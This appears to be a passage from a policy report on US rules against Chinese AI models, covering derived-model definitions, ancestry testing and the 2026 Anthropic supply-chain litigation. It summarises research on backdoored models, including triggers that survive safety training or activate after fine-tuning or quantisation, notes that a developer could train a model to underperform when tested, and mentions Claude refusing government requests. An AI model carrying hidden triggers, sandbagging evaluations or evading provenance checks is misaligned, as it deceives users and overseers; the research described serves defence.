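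Whether a rule covers a model such as Kimi K3 can depend on the capability threshold officials choose. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reviews the model's results in the joint British and American tests of July 2026. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 recent flaws in a web browser's engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, which the most capable closed models achieved on an average of 20 tasks.

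In the simulated attack on a company network, the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 succeeded in one. A rule covering any model able to finish the attack even once would include Kimi K3, but a rule requiring success in at least half the attempts would not.

Small benchmarks also make borderline decisions unreliable. With 41 pass-or-fail tasks, a score of 32% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is larger than Kimi K3's lead over the previous open model. The testers also switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't describe those models as customers normally get them.

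A government institute can run such tests, but most organisations that use models can't. A developer could train its model to perform badly when it recognises a test. Even an accurate result can go out of date, because users may later give the model better tools or fine-tune it for hacking.

The larger objection is that a model's capability mostly measures its danger to people other than its user. A bank doesn't become easier to attack because its customer-service model is good at hacking. To protect the bank, officials could instead measure the model's weaknesses, such as how often it obeys instructions hidden in an email. Based on CAISI's published results, a strict limit on such weaknesses might have excluded DeepSeek's 2025 models and admitted GLM-5.2, although both developers are Chinese. Neither the DeepSeek bills nor the export rules contain such a limit.

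### A published list

With a list, officials make the difficult judgement instead of users. The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021. The June 2026 edition includes nearly 200 entities in industries such as AI, chips and e-commerce, according to Faegre Drinker.

Being on the list doesn't by itself stop American companies from dealing with a listed company, but other laws attach consequences to it. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From 30 June 2027 it also can't buy goods or services that include something a listed company "produced or developed", even through a contractor's supply chain. The word "developed" fits a Chinese model inside an American vendor's product better than "sold" would.

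The Section 1260H list contains companies, not models. It is easy to check if the buyer knows who developed a model, but it doesn't help a buyer who can't find out which model is inside a vendor's product. The list is also always somewhat out of date, because a new company can release a popular model long before officials examine it, and a listed company can move its AI team into a business that officials haven't connected to it.

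Any list also needs criteria for inclusion. The Section 1260H list is based on links to the Chinese military, which could matter for espionage but have little to do with whether a model writes insecure code. The No Adversarial AI Act would have officials list AI from developers tied to foreign adversaries. This combines a list with the nationality test, so agencies would not each have to trace a developer's owners. But a mistaken or outdated entry would affect every agency at once.

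### The White House framework's "covered model"

The White House framework of August 2026 uses "covered model" in a different sense. American developers may submit closed models to the government before release, and the government reviews them under mutually agreed security terms. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it is "a pre-release cooperation mechanism". Developers don't have to take part, and a source familiar with the discussions described only one incentive, the government's goodwill.

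In a supply-chain rule, a covered model is one that an organisation may not buy or use. Under the White House framework, it is one that a developer lets the government examine, and organisations can buy it normally once it is released. Kimi K3 is outside the framework, but a future ban could still cover it. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, so a company that wrote "no covered models" into a supplier contract would have to define the term itself.

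Exempting open models also exempts most of the leading Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, sees a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the exemption could help Chinese companies. Any such help is likely to be small while the reviews are voluntary, because an American developer that finds them too slow can decline to take part.

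### The tests applied to four cases

The table applies each test to three unmodified models, one of them used in two ways, from an American user's point of view. The developer that moved to Singapore is hypothetical. The capability row tests for hacking ability at the level of the best closed models.

| Test | Kimi K3 on Moonshot's servers | Kimi K3's weights on an American cloud | Open model from a developer that moved from China to Singapore (hypothetical) | Closed American frontier model | Risks the test tracks |
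|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named developer (S. 765) | No | No | No, unless High Flyer owns the developer | No | Mainly data sent to the named developer |
| Country and owners | Yes | Yes | Depends on who owns and controls it, and on the date that counts | No | Data demands, government-ordered triggers and withheld releases, all indirectly |
| Continuing control | Yes | Probably not, unless licence terms count as control | No, if the user runs a fixed copy | No | Data, and changes to or loss of a hosted model |
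| Training compute (4E091, removed in November 2026) | Exempt if the licence counts as publication | Same | Exempt if the licence counts as publication | Yes at $10^{26}$ operations, unless a larger open model exists | None of the five; misuse by others |
| Measured capability | No | No | Unknown until someone tests it | Yes | None of the five; misuse by others |
| Published list (Section 1260H) | Only if Moonshot is on the list | Only if Moonshot is on the list | Only if the developer is on the list | No | Ties to the Chinese military |

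Only the continuing-control test treats the two ways of using Kimi K3 differently. A government worried mainly about data should therefore prefer it to a nationality test, which would also ban the American copy without improving privacy. For a government worried about triggers, permitting one copy and banning the other makes no sense, because both contain the same weights.

None of the six tests looks for malicious code in the download, which depends on the particular copy.

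The Singapore developer is the hardest case because different versions of the nationality test give different results. Suppose its founders are Chinese citizens who trained one model in Hangzhou, moved the company's headquarters to Singapore, bought out their Chinese investors and then trained a second model there. A test based on current headquarters would cover neither model, but the ICTS rules would probably cover both because they include companies that Chinese citizens control from abroad. If the purpose is to prevent triggers that Beijing orders, the case for covering the first model is stronger, because the developer was under Chinese jurisdiction when it trained the weights. The case for covering the second depends on whether Beijing can still put pressure on the founders, perhaps through relatives or property in China, which a company register won't show.

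## When a derived model counts as covered

A rule that names a developer or a country also has to specify how it applies when somebody else builds on the developer's model. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to settle this in its FASCSA order against DeepSeek, published in October 2026. Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's own products and also "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The order can therefore cover an American vendor's product even if the vendor has never dealt with DeepSeek.

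### Two readings of "developed using"

On a narrow reading, the phrase covers products that run a DeepSeek model, either on the vendor's machines or through DeepSeek's API. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* takes this reading, describing the order as covering applications "incorporating DeepSeek models". On a broad reading, the phrase covers anything made with DeepSeek's help, including a model trained on DeepSeek's answers and even an accounting program whose author asked DeepSeek to fix a bug. The law firm Wiley leans towards the broad reading in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), which tells contractors to look for products "created using DeepSeek".

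The words "developed using" support the broad reading, because they describe how someone made a product rather than what it contains. "Implementations" supports a narrower reading. An implementation is usually a working installation, and a file of DeepSeek's answers isn't one, though someone had to run an installation to produce them.

DHS's reasons, most of which concern data reaching China, don't settle which reading is right. An accounting program written with DeepSeek's help sends no data to China, which favours the narrow reading. But DeepSeek's weights on an American server send none either, and the narrow reading plainly covers those. According to Bot Mutiny, DHS wrote only one sentence about the models themselves, saying that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and the research it cited there was about DeepSeek's iPhone app.

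The phrase also appears only in the half of the order that covers removal. The purchasing half, as Legal 500 quotes it, covers DeepSeek, its affiliates "and their products", and IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) describes the same difference. If the order is read literally, an agency could buy an American product built on DeepSeek and then have to remove it at once. DHS almost certainly did not intend that, and a cautious purchasing officer will treat both halves as equally broad.

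Under either reading, the only derived models the order covers are those based on DeepSeek. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that the order names no other Chinese model. The order would not stop a vendor from replacing DeepSeek with Qwen and keeping its federal customers.

### Narrower wording for military and intelligence systems

The War Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek, neither of which gives reasons. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that these two orders and the civilian order all define the covered products differently, and that the civilian order is broader because it includes products developed using DeepSeek.

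Whether an order covers a derived model can depend on the order's verb. An earlier intelligence order required agencies to remove products "provided by" Acronis, according to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* (2025). If an order against DeepSeek used the same words, a lawyer could argue either way about an American company's fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek model, since the American company provided the product and DeepSeek provided the weights. The order would not cover a model whose only connection to DeepSeek was training on its answers.

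Congress had already restricted DeepSeek by statute in the most sensitive systems, so giving those systems the narrower rule is less backwards than it seems. The defence authorisation act for 2026 bars "Covered AI" from work on defence and intelligence contracts, and the definition depends on who developed the AI and who owns the developer, according to the law firm Freshfields. A separate provision for intelligence agencies covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. A "developed by" test is easier to apply than a "developed using" test when a company trains a model from scratch, but it is much less helpful for a fine-tuned model because that has two developers.

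### What passes from parent to child

For each case, the table shows what a new product inherits from a covered model and whether the DHS phrase would cover the product if the parent model were DeepSeek.

| How someone made the product | What it takes from the parent | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put unchanged weights in a product | All the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Quantised the model | All the weights, rounded | Covered | Covered |
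| Fine-tuned it | The weights, partly or slightly changed | Probably covered | Covered |
| Merged it with another model | A blend of both models' weights | Probably covered | Covered |
| Distilled it into an American base | No weights; habits learned from its answers | Not covered | Covered |
| Used its output as part of the training data | No weights; perhaps some habits | Not covered | Probably covered |
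| Wrote ordinary software with its help | Some lines of code | Not covered | Arguably covered |

Quantisation raises no real difficulty of definition, because nobody would call a rounded copy of the same weights a new model.

A fine-tune is harder to classify because the amount of new training varies widely. If $W$ is one of the parent's tables of weights, the fine-tuned table is $W + \Delta W$. An adapter stores only the change, usually as the product of two thin tables, $\Delta W = BA$. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter might hold two tables of 4,096 by 16, which together contain about 0.8% as many numbers. A vendor could sell the adapter alone and truthfully say that the file contains none of DeepSeek's weights, even though the adapter does nothing useful until the customer combines it with those weights.

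A buyer can't always tell from a model's name whether it derives from Chinese weights. The first K2 Think, which a university in Abu Dhabi and the company G42 released in September 2025, was a fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, but K2 Think V2 uses a base model that the university trained itself. Version 4 of Singapore's SEA-LION comes in one edition built on Qwen3 and another built on Google's Gemma.

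The third is Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor released in March 2026. Cursor started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and added extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Cursor's announcement didn't mention Kimi, but a user found the name in the model's identifier, and Cursor then confirmed the connection. Moonshot said the use was authorised through an American hosting company. On the narrow reading, an order against Moonshot that used DHS's wording would probably cover Composer 2, because its weights are Kimi's with further training.

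Two models of the same design can be merged by combining their weights, for example as $0.9W_A + 0.1W_B$, where $B$ is a covered model from China. Every weight in the result then depends slightly on $B$, so nobody can identify a separate part that came from it. This makes it unclear whether the merged model meets a test based on containing $B$'s weights, but it clearly meets a test based on whether its maker used them.

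Sometimes a developer borrows only one component. In January 2026, South Korea's science ministry removed Naver, the country's largest internet company, from a national programme to build independent AI models. Naver had trained its own language model but had taken the image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers the model can use, from Alibaba's Qwen and left the encoder's weights unchanged. Naver defended this as ordinary engineering, but the ministry wanted participants to train their weights from scratch, so one borrowed component was enough to fail. The American vehicle rule treats an automated driving suite in much the same way.

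Distillation does not copy the original model's weights. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Llama-70B on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. A rule based on who developed the model covers it because DeepSeek did the training. If an American company had trained the same Llama model on the same examples, the weights would be almost identical, but the developer would be American. Only the broad reading of "developed using" would then clearly cover the model.

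Nvidia is already close to that position. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, write that its Nemotron models have long relied heavily on DeepSeek models in their training recipes, and that it is unclear whether the DHS order bans Nemotron too. Such a ban would be strange, because the order is about Chinese servers and Nemotron is an American model that runs on American ones. Training data is also usually a mixture. DeepSeek's models may have written a large part of it, or only rephrased or graded text from elsewhere, and the phrase "developed using" does not distinguish between these cases.

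Counting training on outputs as descent has a further problem, because outputs pass in both directions between American and Chinese developers. In September 2026 three American security agencies alleged that DeepSeek had used answers from American models to train R1 and V3, and that five other Chinese developers had done similar things (NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026)). If they are right, R1 partly descends from American models, and Nemotron descends from those same models by way of Chinese ones. AI-written text is also all over the public web, so a strict rule of this kind would soon cover nearly every new model.

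Ordinary software written with a model is the furthest removed from it. The government has addressed such software once, in its dispute with Anthropic over whether the company was a supply-chain risk. According to Mondaq's *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues*, the government agreed that a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a military system without breaching one of its two designations of the company. That concession doesn't protect a contractor who writes code with DeepSeek. The designation rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the related purchasing clause covers technology bought "for inclusion in a covered system". But the clause that applies FASCSA orders to contractors also restricts what they use while doing the work, and National Law Review says contractors are "left to speculate" about what counts as use.

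The rules could reasonably leave such software out. CrowdStrike's tests suggest that DeepSeek sometimes writes insecure code, but another programmer can read and fix that code, which nobody can do with weights.

### Two possible cut-offs

If officials wanted a number that separates a new model from an altered old one, they could borrow one from European AI law. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute:

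$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}.$$

The guidelines use this threshold to decide who must give regulators documents about the model, not who is free of Chinese influence. A supply-chain rule could still use the same threshold and treat any model modified beyond it as the modifier's own.

Very few fine-tunes would cross it. On the earlier estimate of $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for DeepSeek's V3, a modifier would need more than $1.1 \times 10^{24}$. With 37 billion weights in use for each token, that means training on

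$$D = \frac{1.1 \times 10^{24}}{6 \times 37 \times 10^{9}} \approx 5 \times 10^{12}$$

tokens, or about five trillion. A company that fine-tuned V3 on a billion tokens of its own documents would use 0.007% of the original compute. SEA-LION's developers went much further and trained the Qwen3 edition on about 100 billion tokens in South-East Asian languages. But Alibaba had trained the base on about 36 trillion, so they added only 0.3%.

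By contrast, Composer 2 would count as a new model on Cursor's figures, even though it began as Kimi. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base, though nobody outside Cursor can check this. That would make Cursor's share about three times the original compute and nine times the European limit.

American export rules normally don't apply to a product made abroad with controlled American parts if those parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% if it is going to one of a few heavily sanctioned countries. A rule on AI models could use the reverse test, based on the share of an American product's value that is Chinese.

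A limit on the Chinese share of a product's value is hard to apply when the model's weights are free. A vendor that charges $50,000 for a product built on DeepSeek paid nothing for the model, so the Chinese share is $0/50{,}000 = 0\%$. If an accountant instead enters the $15,000 that a comparable model would have cost to license, the share is 30% and the product is over the limit. Measuring the share of weights left unchanged is also unreliable. A product with an adapter would be about 99% DeepSeek, but full fine-tuning may change every weight slightly, which would put the share at 0%. Commerce rejected a minimum share of Chinese code in the vehicle rule for similar reasons.

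A more serious fault in both cut-offs is that compute and price are poor indicators of whether a model contains a hidden trigger. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to implant one. Later training might use billions of operations for every one the attacker used and still leave the behaviour intact.

### Whether triggers survive

The best-known experiment on this is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), most of them at Anthropic. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer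 than they were.

Souly and colleagues, however, found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. The two results are compatible, since persistence depends on how someone implanted the behaviour and what the later training contains. An ordinary company fine-tuning a model on legal documents has no reason to include the trigger, so its training may do nothing to weaken the behaviour.

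Worse, an attacker can design a model to become harmful only after someone else modifies it. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that behaved normally when released and began to misbehave only after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built models that looked harmless at full precision, but compressing them by quantising them into a popular format raised the rate of insecure code by as much as 88.7 percentage points. The quantised copy is legally the easiest case, but it can be more dangerous than the parent a laboratory tested, so an agency should test the version it will run.

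Merging a backdoored model with others often weakens the backdoor. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) found that merging cut the success rate of attacks not designed for it by about 75% on average. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) showed with image models that an attacker who expects a merge can make the backdoor survive it.

The evidence on distillation is more reassuring, because hidden traits seem to pass mainly between models with the same base. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it generate only lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different bases. A hidden trait can therefore pass through innocent-looking data from one version of Qwen to another,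 but probably not from DeepSeek to Llama.

A study by the San Francisco company CTGT fits this. CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. When asked the same question, the new model said that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT sells distilled models, though it says these don't use Chinese models. The study tested for censorship, not triggers. However, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's own distilled Llama behaved much like R1 on politically sensitive programming tasks. The likely explanation is that a student model copies whatever appears in its training examples. CTGT's model was meant for finance, and DeepSeek's answers to valuation problems would rarely mention Xinjiang.

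The same reasoning applies to triggers. If nobody types the trigger while collecting DeepSeek's answers, the answers contain no example of the bad behaviour. This does not guarantee that a model trained on those answers is free of the backdoor. Chen and colleagues (*Taught Well Learned Ill*, 2025) trained image classifiers whose backdoor stayed dormant in the teacher and became active in the student, even though the student learned from clean pictures. Whether anyone can do this with a large language model that learns only from text is an open question.

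On this evidence, a rule aimed at triggers should treat fine-tunes and quantised copies the same way as the models they were made from, however much further training they have had. The case is much weaker for covering a model from a different family whose only link to DeepSeek is that it was trained on DeepSeek's answers.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

Any such rule needs a way to find out what a model descends from when the vendor doesn't say. With the weights of both models, this is now fairly reliable. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, exploit the fact that the units inside a layer have no natural order. Two models that started from different random numbers have no reason to resemble each other unit by unit. The test measures how similar they are, then shuffles one model's units $T$ times and measures again. If $k$ of the shuffled versions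 match at least as well as the real one, the probability of so close a match between unrelated models is at most

$$p = \frac{k+1}{T+1}.$$

If none of 99 shuffles produces an equal match, the probability of such a match between unrelated models is 1%. The test correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models. Someone hiding a model's origin could defeat this test by reordering the model's units, which doesn't change what the model does. A second version matches up the units first and can also find single borrowed parts, but it gives no exact probability.

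Cruder comparisons can wrongly suggest that one model was derived from another. During the Korean programme, the head of a rival company accused the start-up Upstage of deriving its Solar Open model from Z.ai's GLM, because some of the two models' scaling weights were very similar. Those weights tend to be similar even in unrelated models. Upstage opened its training records to outside experts, and the accuser apologised. Naver, by contrast, admitted the borrowing that a comparison had found in its encoder.

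Weight comparison also can't see distillation. Applied to R1-Distill-Llama-70B, it would correctly report that the model descends from Llama and reveal nothing about DeepSeek.

When a product runs on a vendor's servers, the buyer can examine only its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another, which checks whether the two continue the same prompts identically more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the real relationships, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. The largest model tested had about four billion weights, far fewer than the models in dispute. With the same detection rate, the test would miss ten to twenty of every hundred vendors secretly using a covered model, and a vendor could probably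 lower its risk of detection by training the model further or filtering its answers.

Identifying a distilled model's teacher is harder still. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that overlap in wording was unreliable evidence, and that the student's habits of sentence structure were a better clue. But their method picks from a list of candidate teachers, so it will pick the wrong model if the real teacher isn't on the list.

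An agency has to rely mostly on what developers disclose about distillation and synthetic data. Brand and Lambert can raise the question about Nemotron because Nvidia publishes most of its training data and detailed technical reports. A competitor that used as much of DeepSeek's output but published nothing would pass the same inquiry, so the broad reading of "developed using" gives developers a reason to stop publishing.

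## Supply-chain and export powers used on an American developer

The orders against DeepSeek are based on China's power over a Chinese company. In 2026 the US government also used supply-chain and export powers against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and in June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models. The main question in the Pentagon case was whether a "supply-chain risk" must involve hostile interference by an adversary or can be any supplier the government finds unreliable. Two courts considered this under different statutes, and Anthropic won in one and lost in the other.

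### What 10 U.S.C. § 3252 covers

Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The law lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as those used in intelligence work, military command or weapons. The Pentagon's standard notice to bidders, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), repeats the legal definition. A supply-chain risk is the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system, at any stage from design to maintenance, to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it.

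If Beijing ordered DeepSeek to train a trigger into a model that later ran in a military command system, that would fit the definition almost perfectly. Insecure code that the model produced by accident would fit badly, because nobody would have acted with malice. The statute doesn't define "adversary" or limit the word to foreigners, but the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

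The Secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

### The contract dispute

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon later received special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the Pentagon did with the model. The Pentagon gave Anthropic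 a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

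On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a security risk and the second treats it as essential to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

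### The directive and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

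The two formal designations are dated 3 March. One used § 3252, and the other used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a part of FASCSA that lets the head of an agency act without the council behind the Acronis order. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington that it received the formal determination under § 4713 on 19 March, ten days after it went to court.

Contractors heard several versions of what they could no longer do:

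- Hegseth's post barred them from any business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with the military.
- The § 3252 letter only excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems, as a contractor or subcontractor.
- On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products off all Pentagon systems within 180 days and applied the prohibition to all contracts with defence companies.
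- In court, Justice Department lawyers said that the § 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing military software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban in Hegseth's post and did not defend it. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

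### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The first, in San Francisco, challenged the § 3252 designation and both social media posts. The second challenged the § 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, which hears such appeals under FASCSA. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the posts and the § 3252 designation while the San Francisco case continued. The Pentagon could still choose another AI supplier by lawful means.

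Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, set out the government's justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after the president and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael argued that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto", and that it could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He said the Pentagon would then depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

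In later declarations he gave two examples. He said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could phone the company for an exception to one of its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use.

Anthropic replied that it couldn't do what Michael feared, because it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Installing a new version meant replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each replacement before approving it. The company argued that the real purpose was to punish it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

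The government had no evidence to contradict this account of the technology, and it changed its argument. By the summer its lawyers were saying the danger was that Anthropic might "poison" future versions of Claude before delivering them. They accepted that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can read, but said Anthropic differed from other developers because the Pentagon could no longer trust it.

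On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that § 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". A supplier doesn't become a potential saboteur by arguing stubbornly about its contract. If it did, she reasoned, the Secretary could exclude any company he found difficult, and the statute's limits would mean nothing.

She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The record showed no real consideration of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. Officials also had not acted as if they feared sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract, and in April agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model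 for cyber defence.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. But she issued a permanent injunction.

The reasoning is strong on § 3252, because "sabotage", "maliciously" and "subvert" all describe hostile conduct, and a company that announces its limits in advance is not acting that way. It would help a Chinese developer much less, because the Pentagon could base its distrust of DeepSeek on Beijing's power to compel the company rather than on anything DeepSeek has said in the press.

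A Chinese company might still win on procedure. Lin cited a 2026 decision in which the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a Chinese military company. But the court left the designation in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

### The broader reading in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation during the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic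 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In June the Pentagon refused to reconsider the designation.

On 25 September the court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that a supply-chain risk requires malice. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design a future model to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract.

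The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with installed copies of Claude Gov. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also relied on cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, Claude had refused requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model.

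Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The two courts differed partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 4713 refers to "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, while § 3252 refers to "an adversary" who may "otherwise subvert" it. A developer can manipulate a product without being an adversary. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

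| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (part of FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Purchases affected | National security systems | Information technology more widely |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Designation unlawful (San Francisco, 27 August 2026) | Designation upheld (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026) |
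| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force; request for rehearing pending |

The free-speech rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin found unlawful retaliation, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the same complaint, even though Hegseth had made both designations on the same day over the same dispute. The rulings may differ because Lin was also judging the two posts, which attacked Anthropic's politics and included much wider bans.

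On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the meantime, contractors may not use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, but civilian agencies may still buy them.

The majority's reading is attractive to a military buyer because a system that refuses an order in combat is equally useless whatever the developer's motives. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and every developer could deliver a worse version next time. Almost any AI supplier would satisfy a test based on those two facts, so it would be mainly up to the Secretary which ones to exclude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* predicts that the government will be able to use FASCSA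 against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. If the Pentagon only wants a model without those restrictions, it can buy from another supplier and doesn't need a power that also stops its contractors from using the product.

### The June letters on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department used a different power on 12 June when it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce doesn't have to publish such letters. The National Law Review notes that when Commerce restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China this way in April 2025, the only public record was Nvidia's stock-market filing.

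The licence requirement for foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied worldwide, including to foreign staff in Anthropic's American offices. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

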